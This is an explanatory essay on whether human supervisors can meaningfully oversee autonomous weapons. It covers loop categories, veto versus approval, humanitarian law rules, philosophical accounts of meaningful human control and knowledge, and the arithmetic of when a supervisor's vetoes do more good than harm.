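# Can a human supervisor judge an autonomous weapon's decisions?

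## What does it mean to supervise an autonomous weapon?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mostly against incoming missiles. Many governments hold that a person should watch over these weapons and be able to stop them.

Much of the literature starts from the definition in the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, which counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). "Engage" here means attack. The 2012 version used the phrase "human operator", and the 2023 revision dropped the word "human", as Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy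 in Weapons Systems* (2023) pointed out. The revision's glossary still defines an operator as a person. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered another update within 90 days, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

The definition includes weapons that an operator can override, so a weapon with a person watching it is still autonomous. It also doesn't have to use artificial intelligence. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, uses nearly the same definition. According to its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), such a weapon measures things like heat, shape, speed or radar signals, and strikes when the measurements match a stored "target profile". Whoever activates the weapon knows the profile, but not which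 object will match it, or exactly when and where. Supervision is one way to restore human judgement about the particular strike.

### Three positions on the loop

Military writers describe the human role by its place in a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. The definitions here follow the philosopher Nathan Wood's *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026).

An in-the-loop weapon attacks only after a person approves the particular attack. The US company Anduril's Altius drones reportedly work this way. The drone finds a possible target and the operator decides whether it strikes, according to an interview with the company's chief executive in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) also counts "fire and forget" missiles as in-the-loop, since a person picks the target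 before the missile steers itself towards it.

An on-the-loop weapon attacks by itself while a person, the supervisor, watches and can stop it. The standard example is the close-in weapon, a fast-firing gun that protects a ship from missiles in the last moments before impact. The US Navy's version is the Phalanx. The ICRC lists close-in weapons among the human-supervised systems that let the user cancel or suspend an attack.

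Nobody can stop or redirect an off-the-loop weapon (some writers say "out of the loop") after it is activated. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, searches for enemy radars and destroys the ones it detects. A more recent example is the V2U, a Russian drone that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, chooses and attacks targets even where jamming cuts off radio control.

The ICRC reports that almost all autonomous weapons now in use have a human operator who watches in real time and can intervene, and that most operate where there are no civilians. It also says armed forces are moving towards using them against more kinds of targets and in more kinds of places.

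### One attack, step by step

Take a warship whose close-in gun is running in automatic mode, with a supervisor at a console. An object appears low over the sea.

1. Detect. The radar picks up the object. The supervisor can already act, by putting the gun on hold or by blocking fire in that direction.
2. Classify. The software compares the object's speed, heading and other measurements with the target profile for an incoming missile. Knowledge from outside the system is worth most at this step. A supervisor who knows that a friendly helicopter is due back along that bearing knows something the software may not.
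3. Track. The radar follows the object and the software predicts its path. The supervisor gains a little time, and can see whether the object goes on behaving like a missile.
4. Select. Out of everything it is tracking, the software picks this object as the one to attack. This is the last step at which the supervisor can prevent the attack altogether.
5. Fire. The gun opens fire without asking. The supervisor can now only cut the burst short.
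6. Abort. What the supervisor can still save depends on the munition. Nobody can call back a bullet. A drone that circles before it dives can sometimes be waved off very late, if the radio link holds.

At every step, the supervisor has better evidence but fewer options.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines a supervised weapon as one whose operators can intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This requirement is less demanding than preventing every wrongful engagement, meaning every attack that the law or the orders given forbid because of the person or object attacked. A supervisor who fails to stop a first mistaken shot but stops the next five could well satisfy it.

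### A veto is not an approval

The supervisor in this sequence can veto, or stop, an attack that the machine has chosen. If the supervisor does nothing, the attack goes ahead, whereas a weapon with an operator in the loop does not attack unless the operator approves.

Suppose, for illustration, that a supervisor's attention lapses during one attack in ten. If the weapon needs approval, those attacks don't happen and some targets are missed. If it attacks unless the supervisor vetoes, they all go ahead without anyone having examined them. The same is true when the supervisor is confused, the screen freezes or the radio link breaks.

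Approvers and supervisors also need different evidence. An approver needs some reason to think the attack is right, while a supervisor needs some reason to think it is wrong, and needs it before the weapon fires. An approver who is unsure can wait, but if an unsure supervisor waits, the attack goes ahead. Ordering supervisors to stop the weapon whenever they are in doubt would fix that, but it would also cause more false vetoes, which are vetoes of attacks that would have been lawful and intended.

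A ship under missile attack could be lost while its weapon waits for human approval. This is the serious argument for on-the-loop control, in which the weapon fires unless a human stops it. Such control makes sense where hesitation is likely to kill the people the weapon protects. The argument is much weaker for a drone hunting vehicles behind enemy lines, where a few minutes' delay may mean only a missed opportunity to strike.

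### Why the labels mislead

It is tempting to treat in-, on- and off-the-loop as properties of the hardware, like calibre. They depend at least as much on circumstances.

Speed most clearly exposes the disagreement over what counts as supervision. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, classes the Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome missile defence and automatic sentry guns as out of the loop, even though a person can switch them off, because a human's ability to monitor and react is so far below the machine's. The ICRC counts close-in weapons as supervised. Both descriptions fit the equipment, but they differ on whether an off switch counts as supervision when there is hardly time to reach it. A person can supervise a close-in gun firing at a slow aircraft, but may only be able to watch when the same gun, in the same mode, fires at a fast missile.

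Giving one operator more weapons to supervise has a similar effect. According to Just Security, Anduril advertises teams of drones under a single operator. One person can study each strike that one drone proposes. If thirty drones find targets in the same minute, most of them have to wait, or the operator starts approving strikes by reflex, or the unit changes the setting so that the drones attack unless someone objects. Changing the setting turns an in-the-loop weapon into an on-the-loop one, even though the hardware stays the same.

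A weapon that loses its radio link can move further out of human control. Some analysts concluded from a 2021 UN report that the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, had attacked in Libya's civil war with no link to an operator, and so off the loop. The maker disputes this and says that a human operator carries out the drone's strikes. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of the directive, had already required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft not start choosing their own targets when communications failed.

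Policy also changes which category a weapon falls into. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator on the loop, while its chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on each attack. In June 2026, a Defense Department official told the news site NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been "in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). But Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the directive's 2023 revision at the Pentagon, had already written in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that there is no requirement for a human in the loop. The directive's definitions support him, since they cover weapons that attack without any approval.

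A label on a data sheet is little help in judging whether a person could have stopped a given attack. We also need to know how fast the attack unfolded, how many others were under way, and whether the operator's link to the weapon was working.

### The supervisor, the commander and the software

Discussions of "the human" can easily conflate the commander and the supervisor. The commander orders the weapon's use and decides where it will operate, for how long and against what kind of target. The supervisor watches the weapon once it is in use. One person may do both jobs in a small unit, but the jobs require different judgments. The commander has to judge a whole class of possible attacks, and may have hours and a legal adviser to help, while the supervisor has to judge a single attack, perhaps in seconds and from a screen.

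The ICRC places the main legal burden on the commander, who must be satisfied before activating the weapon that every strike it might make would be lawful. The ICRC also wants supervision and timely intervention. This is consistent with the commander's prior judgment if the supervisor's task is to notice what the commander could not foresee.

Ordinary warfare already divides judgement among several people. *Autonomous weapons* (Ekelhof, 2018), a post on the ICRC's blog by a researcher on military targeting, describes an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a night of cloud and heavy rain. Staff on the ground have vetted the target and estimated the risk to civilians. The pilot loads the coordinates, flies to within range and presses the release when the aircraft's computer suggests it. The pilot never sees the compound and does no legal analysis. It would therefore be unfair to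 judge the supervisor of an autonomous weapon against an imaginary soldier who sees and decides everything. But people have chosen and checked the F-16's target beforehand, whereas the supervisor of an autonomous weapon may be the first person to look at the particular target.

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for people but does not itself attack. The ICRC leaves such software out of its definition of autonomous weapons because it exists to aid a human decision. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues for treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right, which would make the targeting software part of the weapon. The narrower usage preserves an important distinction, because a person must act on a recommendation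 before it can hurt anyone.

### What the supervisor is checking

A supervisor needs a standard for deciding when to veto a weapon's decision. Part of that standard comes from the mission's orders, and the rest from international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Three of the law's rules matter most.

- Distinction: attacks may be directed only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. The weapon has matched a long tube on a lorry to a rocket launcher, and the supervisor sees that it is a drainpipe.
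- Proportionality: an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm to be expected is excessive in relation to the military advantage. The launcher is real, but it is one old launcher parked against the wall of a full hospital.
- Precautions: those who attack must do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and must call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. A school bus drives onto the bridge just before the strike, and waiting a minute would let it cross.

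These questions vary in difficulty. A missile flying at a warship is a military objective by its nature, and on the open sea there may be no civilians at risk. A house is a civilian object unless the enemy is using it for military purposes, and a fighter who has surrendered or is badly wounded is no longer a lawful target. The ICRC considers such cases ill-suited to target profiles because the status of a person or building depends on context and can change quickly, which also makes these cases hard for a supervisor to judge. Decades of experience with ship defences is therefore weak evidence of how well anyone could supervise attacks in a town.

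### "Meaningful human control"

Diplomats and philosophers use the phrase "meaningful human control" for human involvement substantial enough to count as control. Wood traces it to Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaign group, who urged the UK government in 2013 to regulate autonomous weapons. Moyes asked for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", but the group said little in its early papers about what that would involve.

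What counts as "meaningful human control" is still in dispute. Wood objects that some versions amount to a ban on off-the-loop weapons, because they require human involvement during the attack. Ekelhof thinks the phrase wrongly focuses attention on the operator at the trigger, when in practice control is spread across planners, lawyers and commanders. The US government prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Congressional Research Service interprets as human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not necessarily manual control of it. The UN's expert group on autonomous weapons has moved to "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood suspects that some states had come to find the older phrase too political.

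The campaign group Article 36 holds that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates that they should, without understanding the situation, is not in control in any substantive sense. A US delegation similarly told the UN group that an operator who approves strikes by reflex exercises little judgement, if any, in a statement quoted in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020). Article 36 concludes that the person needs more control over each attack, whereas the US delegation concluded that judgement can also be built into the automation.

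## What must a supervisor know for supervision to count?

How much a supervisor must know depends on the supervisor's role, and the debate over autonomous weapons has produced three views of that role. The supervisor may be a fail-safe who catches mistakes that the weapon's built-in safeguards miss. The supervisor may bear accountability, so that somebody answers for an unlawful attack. Or the supervisor may act as a moral agent, so that a human rather than a machine decides whether a person dies.

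Many advocates of human control want all three roles, but each requires different knowledge. For example, a drone might mistake a drainpipe on a lorry for a rocket launcher.

- A fail-safe has to recognise the drainpipe before the drone strikes. Knowing that the drone sometimes makes this mistake helps, but doesn't settle whether it is making it now.
- A person who bears accountability has to know what the drone is liable to do, and that they will have to answer for it.
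- A moral agent has to know that there is a driver in the cab, and has to weigh whether to kill him. That holds even if the pipe really is a launcher and the driver is a lawful target.

Someone can fill the second role without protecting anybody. A commander who uses a weapon to gain an advantage, knowing that it can't comply with the laws of war, is clearly to blame for the result, but that doesn't make civilians any safer. The third role hardly arises when a ship's gun fires at a missile, because the missile carries no people.

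*Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment with people who oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who did. The paper concludes that the knowledge an overseer needs depends on the goal. This knowledge matters most when the overseer is supposed to prevent ethically bad outcomes, and may matter less when the aim is only better performance. A supervisor who serves as a fail-safe is there to prevent wrongful attacks, so the standard here is what that role requires them to know.

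### Who has to understand the weapon?

Much of the philosophical work on control starts from *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), which draws on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the way they decided on it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone compelled by a phobia fails the first test, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. The paper extends both tests from a single mind to a system of people and machines.

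The first test becomes the tracking condition, which requires the arrangement to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. For example, if the presence of children is a reason not to strike, their presence must change what happens.

The second becomes the tracing condition. It must be possible to trace what the system does back to the understanding of at least one person who helped design it or uses it. That person must understand, or at least be in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it might have, and that other people may rightly hold them to account for those effects.

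The tracing condition requires one person to understand both the weapon's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Suppose the programmers know exactly how limited a weapon is but assume that the commander is responsible for its use. The commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates the weapon because of a lack of training. Nobody then meets the condition, even though everyone has acted in good faith.

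The first kind of understanding is demanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon:

- its range, accuracy and explosive power compared with weapons that people operate, and whether civilians may be in the area
- whether it can comply with the law in that particular place
- whether the mission may need closer supervision
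- whether the staff could switch it off immediately
- whether the enemy could tamper with it or take it over
- how well trained its operators are

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders will manage all this just because a procedure tells them to.

But a designer or a general can satisfy the tracing condition while the supervisor at the console understands very little. Umbrello (2021) accepts this in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*. He writes that a commander with a kill switch and a live view of the weapon may still not understand why it acts as it does, and that control may then lie with the designers or the military institution. That may be enough for assigning blame, but it doesn't help the driver of the lorry, because the designer isn't watching.

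Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe one duty of the person at the controls. Before taking over a cockpit, a pilot should check, or have others check, whether its systems will allow them to do what a pilot ought to do. A pilot who skips the check and later can't avoid a collision is to blame for skipping it. By the same reasoning, supervisors should find out what their console will show them before they agree to rely on it. Designers have a duty to make that check possible.

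### Justified vetoes and lucky ones

The tracking condition is more useful for judging supervision. It draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a true belief is knowledge only if the belief would have been different had the facts been different.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with a tennis example. A viewer leaves a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal to get a coffee. While the viewer is away, rain stops play and the broadcaster switches to last year's final, which Federer won. The viewer comes back, sees Federer win, and turns off the television. Federer then goes on to win this year's match. The viewer's belief that Federer won this year is true and reasonable, but the viewer would have believed it even if Federer had lost.

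It takes only a small step to apply this to a veto. Supervision of an attack counts if two things are true:

- If the attack were wrongful, the supervisor would veto it.
- If the attack were lawful and intended, the supervisor would let it go ahead.

If a supervisor stares at a frozen screen while a weapon carries out ten lawful strikes, the record will show no errors, even though the supervisor would not have stopped the strikes had they been wrongful.

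Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, draws on a wider range of theories of knowledge. She mainly discusses how to design and assess weapons, but her distinctions apply equally well to the people who supervise them. She compares an expert archer, who senses the wind and shoots in a lull, with a novice who shoots rashly. The novice may want to hit the bullseye just as much but lacks the skill. Even an expert can hit it by luck, if a gust carries a poor shot to the centre. Following the philosopher Ernest Sosa, Devitt calls a success "apt" only when it comes from the archer's skill.

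Vetoes can be lucky in the same way. If a supervisor stops one attack in five at random, and 5 out of 100 attacks are wrongful, the supervisor will on average stop 1 wrongful attack and 19 lawful ones. That one veto saves a person just as it would if the supervisor had recognised the mistake, but the next person wrongly targeted has only a one-in-five chance of being saved. A story about a veto that saved lives is therefore weak evidence that supervision works, unless we also know why the supervisor acted.

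A judgement based on bad evidence can also be right by luck. In one of Devitt's examples, a soldier takes a man for a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, is helping him. The man is a civilian, but the soldier is right only by luck, because the charity also treats fighters.

In another case, a soldier in a tank is about to fire at a military building when the surveillance feed shows civilians walking past. The enemy has secretly replaced the feed with a false one, but by coincidence there really are civilians outside. Holding fire is the right decision, but the soldier would also have held fire if the street had been empty. Philosophers invent such cases to test definitions of knowledge, but in war the enemy has a motive to create them, because a false feed could shield a real target with imaginary civilians or hide real ones.

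Supervisors don't need to know that an attack is wrongful before they stop it. Devitt also discusses Bayesian theories, in which belief comes in degrees. Suppose a supervisor thinks there is a 40% chance the lorry belongs to a plumber. That isn't knowledge, but it is a strong reason to stop the attack if little would be lost by waiting. The same doubt about an object flying at a warship might not be enough. The supervisor needs doubts that rise and fall with the facts, and some idea of how much doubt should trigger a veto.

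A supervisor does not always have to explain a doubt. Devitt notes that fighter pilots learn to evade detection without being able to explain how. A practised supervisor might similarly sense that something is wrong with an image before working out what. But a skilled hunch and a baseless one can feel the same, so somebody has to test whether the supervisor's hunches are reliable.

### Knowledge alone is not enough

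A supervisor can know that an attack is wrong and still fail to prevent it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, cover this possibility in a general account of people overseeing AI systems. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. On their account a person is effective in that role if, and only if, they meet four conditions:

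- Causal power: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives them only a "pseudo-option".
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation. This includes what the system is doing, what might go wrong, how they could intervene and what would happen if they did.
- Self-control: the person can choose any of the available actions and carry it out.
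- Fitting intentions: the person wants to do the job properly.

The first three are also the authors' conditions for moral responsibility, so on their view an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. This ties accountability to prevention more closely than tracing does, because the overseer must have the power and the knowledge, not just someone elsewhere in the organisation.

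The supervisor of an off-the-loop weapon lacks causal power. Verdiesen (2024), in *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that meaningful human control is not a sufficient requirement, partly because nobody can intervene once an autonomous weapon is launched. She proposes a broader form of oversight that includes institutions. Her premise is too general, since users can cancel or suspend attacks by many of today's weapons. But where it does hold, even a well-informed supervisor cannot affect the attack after launch.

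The authors allow an overseer to be unsure or even ignorant about some things, provided they know enough to achieve the purpose of the oversight. A supervisor who can see that a supposed launcher is a drainpipe doesn't need to know how the software weighed each pixel. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper by Roff and Richard Moyes, divides the necessary knowledge into three parts: the outcome the user wants, the technology, and the context in which it will operate. The paper also says that people must act while their information about the context is still relevant. A street that was empty in a photograph from this morning may not be empty now.

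Self-control depends heavily on the job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little happens that any normal person's mind would wander. Lack of sleep can have the same effect. Acting quickly does not by itself rule out self-control. If a worker sees that a factory robot is about to injure somebody and hits the stop button by reflex, Sterz and colleagues count that as a real decision.

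A supervisor's intentions can conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who has to check hiring software for unfairness while also picking the best candidates. The supervisor of a ship's gun has a sharper conflict, because wrongly vetoing a shot could kill the supervisor and everyone else aboard. Accountability can also weaken supervision, because people who must file a report each time they override a machine may leave its output alone if they doubt they could justify the override. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the same four conditions, points out that designers can't keep out people with bad intentions, but that motivating and satisfying work may make good intentions more likely.

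Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave the conditions vague, because different settings need different amounts of knowledge and power. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not say how much is enough. They also leave competence off the list, reasoning that it just makes people more likely to gain and keep epistemic access and self-control. For weapons, there is a good case for listing competence separately. Two supervisors can watch the same video and one sees a launcher where the other sees a drainpipe, and a better video link may not help the first supervisor.

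### Impossible, or only difficult?

The political theorist Elke Schwarz makes a more pessimistic argument in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*. In her view, the human is one element in a network of sensors, software and screens, which shapes what they notice and what seems reasonable to do. She thinks it is misleading to picture them as standing outside an AI-enabled weapon and using it as a tool. She identifies three kinds of limit on that person.

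The cognitive limit comes from how people reason. We use slow, deliberate reasoning for weighty or unfamiliar decisions, and quick, automatic reasoning for routine ones. When we reason automatically, we play down ambiguity and overlook missing evidence. Schwarz argues that people tend to rely on automatic reasoning when they work with fast, highly autonomous machines. She connects this with automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or lack of output, over other evidence. People also tend to treat a machine as an expert with its own reasons when they can't see how it works.

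The epistemic limit is that supervisors can't tell what a machine's judgement is based on. One image classifier learned to distinguish wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the background, and it worked well until it was given a picture of a husky in snow. Schwarz also cites studies in which the vision systems of self-driving cars were worse at detecting pedestrians with darker skin. She says an operator who receives an order from a human commander may know something about that commander's training and prejudices, but is unlikely to know the equivalent facts about the software.

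One limit on supervision is time, since weapons like the Phalanx can finish an engagement in seconds. Schwarz quotes Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, who warned that with a machine faster than ourselves "we may not know until too late, when to turn it off".

She concludes that the conditions for human moral agency "cannot be ensured" with these weapons. This is weaker than claiming that nobody can ever meet those conditions, and the three limits differ in how far they support the stronger claim.

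Schwarz allows that training and long experience "might potentially" overcome the cognitive limit, but she argues that AI systems need such frequent software updates that operators never get the chance to form a stable picture of how the weapon behaves. This is a serious practical problem, but it results from how armed forces manage their software. They could freeze a version for the length of a deployment or retrain supervisors after each update, though both options have drawbacks.

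A supervisor's limited understanding of the software is a real barrier to catching some mistakes. If the software is slightly too likely to classify one group of people as fighters, a supervisor who sees one case at a time may never notice the pattern. But many mistakes are visible without any insight into the software. If a classifier mislabels a husky, someone who can see the animal clearly can tell that it is a husky, whatever the classifier was looking at. To catch such mistakes, the supervisor needs evidence that doesn't come from the machine's own conclusion.

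Lack of time can make supervision impossible. If a weapon fires before a person could take in the situation and press a button, no amount of training will help. But this limit depends on the attack, and it doesn't apply to a drone that circles above a vehicle for ten minutes.

The argument is strongest when the three limits are taken together. Armed forces want these weapons largely because machines can handle more information than people can, and faster. When a weapon is used for that reason, its main advantage also makes it hard to supervise. But an army might instead use an autonomous weapon to keep a crew out of danger, and then it could let the weapon act slowly.

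Schwarz also wants killing to remain a troubling act that somebody consciously takes on, which requires more than preventing errors. The trained reflex that Sterz and colleagues accept as a decision might be excellent for preventing wrongful attacks, but it would do little to make the supervisor the kind of moral agent Schwarz has in mind.

### Five working conditions

The following five conditions combine these authors' accounts and adapt them to a supervisor whose only power is a veto, since none of the authors provides a checklist for that role. The conditions assume that the veto works and that the supervisor is willing to use it.

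1. Knowledge of the weapon's limits. The supervisor knows the weapon's operating envelope, which is the range of places, targets and conditions in which testing has established its performance, and knows how it tends to fail. This comes from the tracing condition, except that here the supervisor must have the knowledge personally. If nobody has tested the drone over snow, its supervisor should know that when it starts to snow.
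2. Evidence about the case at hand. The supervisor has information that would look different if the attack were wrongful. This is the tracking condition applied to the supervisor's screen. A box labelled "launcher" is not enough, because the label would be the same whether the software was right or wrong.
3. Competence to judge that evidence. The supervisor can tell a drainpipe from a launcher, or a man surrendering from a man taking aim, and understands what the law and the orders say about each. Devitt's archer supplies the reason: without skill, a correct veto is luck.
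4. Time and attention. The supervisor has long enough to look and think, and is actually looking. This combines the self-control of Sterz and colleagues with the temporal limit that Schwarz describes.
5. Knowledge of when one's own judgement is better than the machine's. The supervisor knows in which kinds of case to overrule the weapon and in which to leave it alone.

The literature is least explicit about the last condition, although a broad reading of epistemic access would include it. It is necessary because a supervisor could meet the other four and still make things worse. Suppose that a careful, well-trained supervisor has a minute to study a grainy night-time image and decides that the vehicle is a tractor, when the weapon's radar has correctly identified it as a launcher. The supervisor has used real evidence and skill, but didn't know that the radar is more reliable than the human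 eye in the dark.

A supervisor who doesn't meet all five conditions may still stop some wrongful attacks, but not reliably. How much the supervisor must know to meet each condition depends on the setting. On the open sea, a few facts about speed and heading may be enough evidence, while in a town the supervisor may have to understand what people are doing and why. Other people can supply some of this knowledge, such as a colleague watching a second camera or an engineer who warns of a known fault, as long as it reaches the person with the veto in time.

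### Why ask more than of an artillery crew?

An obvious objection is that nobody asks this much of people who use ordinary weapons. An artillery crew fires at coordinates, often without seeing the target. Missile operators may know little about how the guidance works, and many can't call a missile back. Umbrello discusses Ekelhof's case of a pilot who bombs an unseen compound, and argues that control belongs to the military organisation as a whole rather than to the individual operator. Devitt observes that when circumstances change after launch, people have usually regarded the resulting deaths as terrible but not immoral, as long as those who fired did their best with what they knew.

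The objection is right that no single person needs to know everything. But the artillery crew, like that pilot, can rely on someone else to have chosen the target, and the supervisor of an autonomous weapon often can't. Umbrello concedes that planning gives weaker control over weapons that have to respond to changing situations, especially on the ground. The comparison with artillery works well for a fixed target that people chose and checked in advance, and the supervisor then has less to judge.

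The two jobs also differ because armed forces and governments present the supervisor as a check on the weapon's choice of target, while nobody presents the gunner as someone who will catch the observer's mistakes. The five conditions describe what it takes to perform that check. A government that thinks these conditions are excessive can argue that the commander's decisions before launch make the weapon safe enough, and stop relying on the supervisor.

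Defenders of autonomous weapons can also argue that artillery kills many civilians, and that an autonomous weapon might kill fewer even if its supervisor understood nothing. If so, that would be a strong reason to prefer the weapon to artillery, but the supervisor would not have contributed to the improvement.

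## When should a person overrule a machine that may be more accurate?

A supervisor who is less accurate than a weapon can still do more good than harm by stopping some of its attacks. Whether this happens depends on how often the weapon picks a wrong target, how well the supervisor can tell those targets from proper ones, and how much worse it is to allow a wrongful attack than to stop a proper one.

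### The arithmetic of a veto

Let p be the share of the machine's attacks that are wrongful. The supervisor vetoes a share h of those wrongful attacks and, by mistake, a share f of the proper ones, meaning attacks that are lawful and intended. A correct veto avoids the cost of a wrongful engagement, while a false veto has a cost of its own. The power of veto therefore helps if:

p · h × (cost of a wrongful engagement) > (1 − p) · f × (cost of a false veto)

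Suppose a weapon chooses 1,000 targets, and its supervisor stops 60% of the wrongful attacks (h = 0.6) but also 10% of the proper ones (f = 0.1). The last column shows how many times worse a wrongful attack must be than wrongly stopping a proper one for the supervisor's interventions to prevent as much harm as they cause.

| Wrongful share (p) | Wrongful attacks stopped | Proper attacks stopped | Vetoes that are right | Break-even cost ratio |
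|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 24% | 3.2 |
| 1% | 6 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 6% | 16.5 |

If 5% of the attacks a weapon proposes are wrongful, it would make 50 mistakes in 1,000 attacks on its own. Under supervision, 20 wrongful attacks still go ahead and the supervisor stops 95 proper ones, for a total of 115 mistakes. If all mistakes were equally bad, the weapon would do better alone.

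The two errors usually aren't equally bad. A drone wrongly stopped from attacking a supply lorry may get another chance tomorrow, but nobody can undo an attack on a family's van. Suppose a wrongful attack is ten times as bad as a false veto. At p = 5%, the supervisor prevents harm equal to 300 false vetoes and makes 95. At p = 1%, the same supervisor prevents harm equal to only 60 false vetoes and makes 99, and so does net harm despite being no less skilled. If a wrongful attack is instead fifty times as bad, the supervisor does net good even at p = 1% (300 against 99), although 94% of the vetoes are mistaken. Many mistaken vetoes therefore don't by themselves show that a supervisor is useless.

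A false veto can also do more harm than a mistaken attack, as it can aboard a ship under missile attack. On land, a rocket launcher spared by a false veto may fire on a town an hour later, so either error can kill civilians.

At p = 5%, the supervised weapon still carries out 20 wrongful attacks along with 855 proper ones. If one wrongful attack outweighs more than about 43 proper ones, it would be better not to use the weapon at all. In this example, supervision is the best of the three options only if one wrongful attack counts as much as roughly 3 to 43 proper ones.

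By the same reasoning, if a wrongful attack is ten times as bad as a false veto, the supervisor should stop any single attack with more than a one-in-eleven chance (about 9%) of being wrongful. In the example, the supervisor's doubt raises that chance from 5% to 24%, which is enough for a veto. With the better weapon, the same doubt raises it from 1% to only 6%, which is below the threshold. A supervisor with only seconds to decide can't do this calculation, so someone has to settle beforehand how much doubt should be enough.

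Ordering supervisors to veto on weaker doubts raises the share of wrongful attacks they stop (h), but also the share of proper attacks they stop (f). Suppose h rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and f from 0.1 to 0.3. If 5% of proposed attacks are wrongful (p = 5%), the order stops 10 more wrongful attacks and 190 more proper ones per 1,000 proposed. That is worthwhile only if a wrongful attack is more than 19 times as bad as a false veto.

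### When the supervisor makes the same mistakes

A supervisor who sees only the picture from the weapon's own sensor is likely to fail in the same cases as the weapon. The single value of h used so far leaves this out, because it treats the supervisor as equally good at catching every mistake.

Suppose that 40 of the 50 wrongful attacks happen because an ordinary vehicle looks like a launcher in the thermal image. The supervisor catches 10% of those and 60% of the other 10. That is 10 of the 50, so h is 0.2 rather than 0.6, and the break-even cost ratio rises from 3.2 to 9.5. A training exercise that included only the mistakes that are easier to catch would have put h at 0.6.

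Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives a formal account of when a second opinion is worth having. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once someone has heard the guru, learning that a thousand followers agree gives them no further evidence. The same is true of a follower who agrees only some of the time, if that follower is just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

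Suppose a supervisor vetoes a share f of proper attacks and a share h of wrongful ones, and lets the rest go ahead. Letting an attack go ahead is evidence that the attack is proper only if h is greater than f. If the two are equal, the vetoes are no better than cancelling attacks at random. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general, and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. This objection does not affect the point about vetoes, which follows from the arithmetic alone.

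According to Goldman, a second opinion can be at least partly independent in two ways. The second person may have a separate source of facts, like another eyewitness, or they may listen to the first person's reasons and look for problems the first person missed. A supervisor has a separate source if there is a second camera or an observer near the road. Without one, the supervisor has to find something in the machine's own picture that the machine got wrong.

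A person can catch more of a machine's errors if the two misread different images. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, using pictures of everyday objects that had been blurred, faded or otherwise distorted. For almost all the models, two people were more likely to fail on the same pictures than a person and a model were. So a person who looks at the machine's picture provides some independent check, and may even be a more independent check on a machine than on a colleague.

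The overlap between human and model errors was still far from zero. People and models gave the same wrong answer for some mildly distorted pictures. Models trained on both images and text made the most human-like errors, so using them for targeting could make the supervisor a less independent check. The data covered only four people for each type and level of distortion. The pictures also weren't designed to deceive, whereas an enemy may build a decoy to fool both the supervisor and the software.

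### Judging a better-informed source

Goldman mainly asks how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. A supervisor who doubts a weapon's choice faces a version of this problem, except that one of the competing opinions is the supervisor's own.

Goldman rejects the view, held by some philosophers, that a layperson's trust in an expert has to be blind. In his example, someone resting in a parked car with their eyes closed hears a bystander describe the passing traffic. It is reasonable to believe the bystander. But if the listener opens their eyes and sees that the bystander is blindfolded, that belief is no longer reasonable, even if the listener knows nothing about cars. Similarly, a supervisor who learns that there is ice on a drone's lens has good reason to doubt the drone's classifications, even without knowing how its software works.

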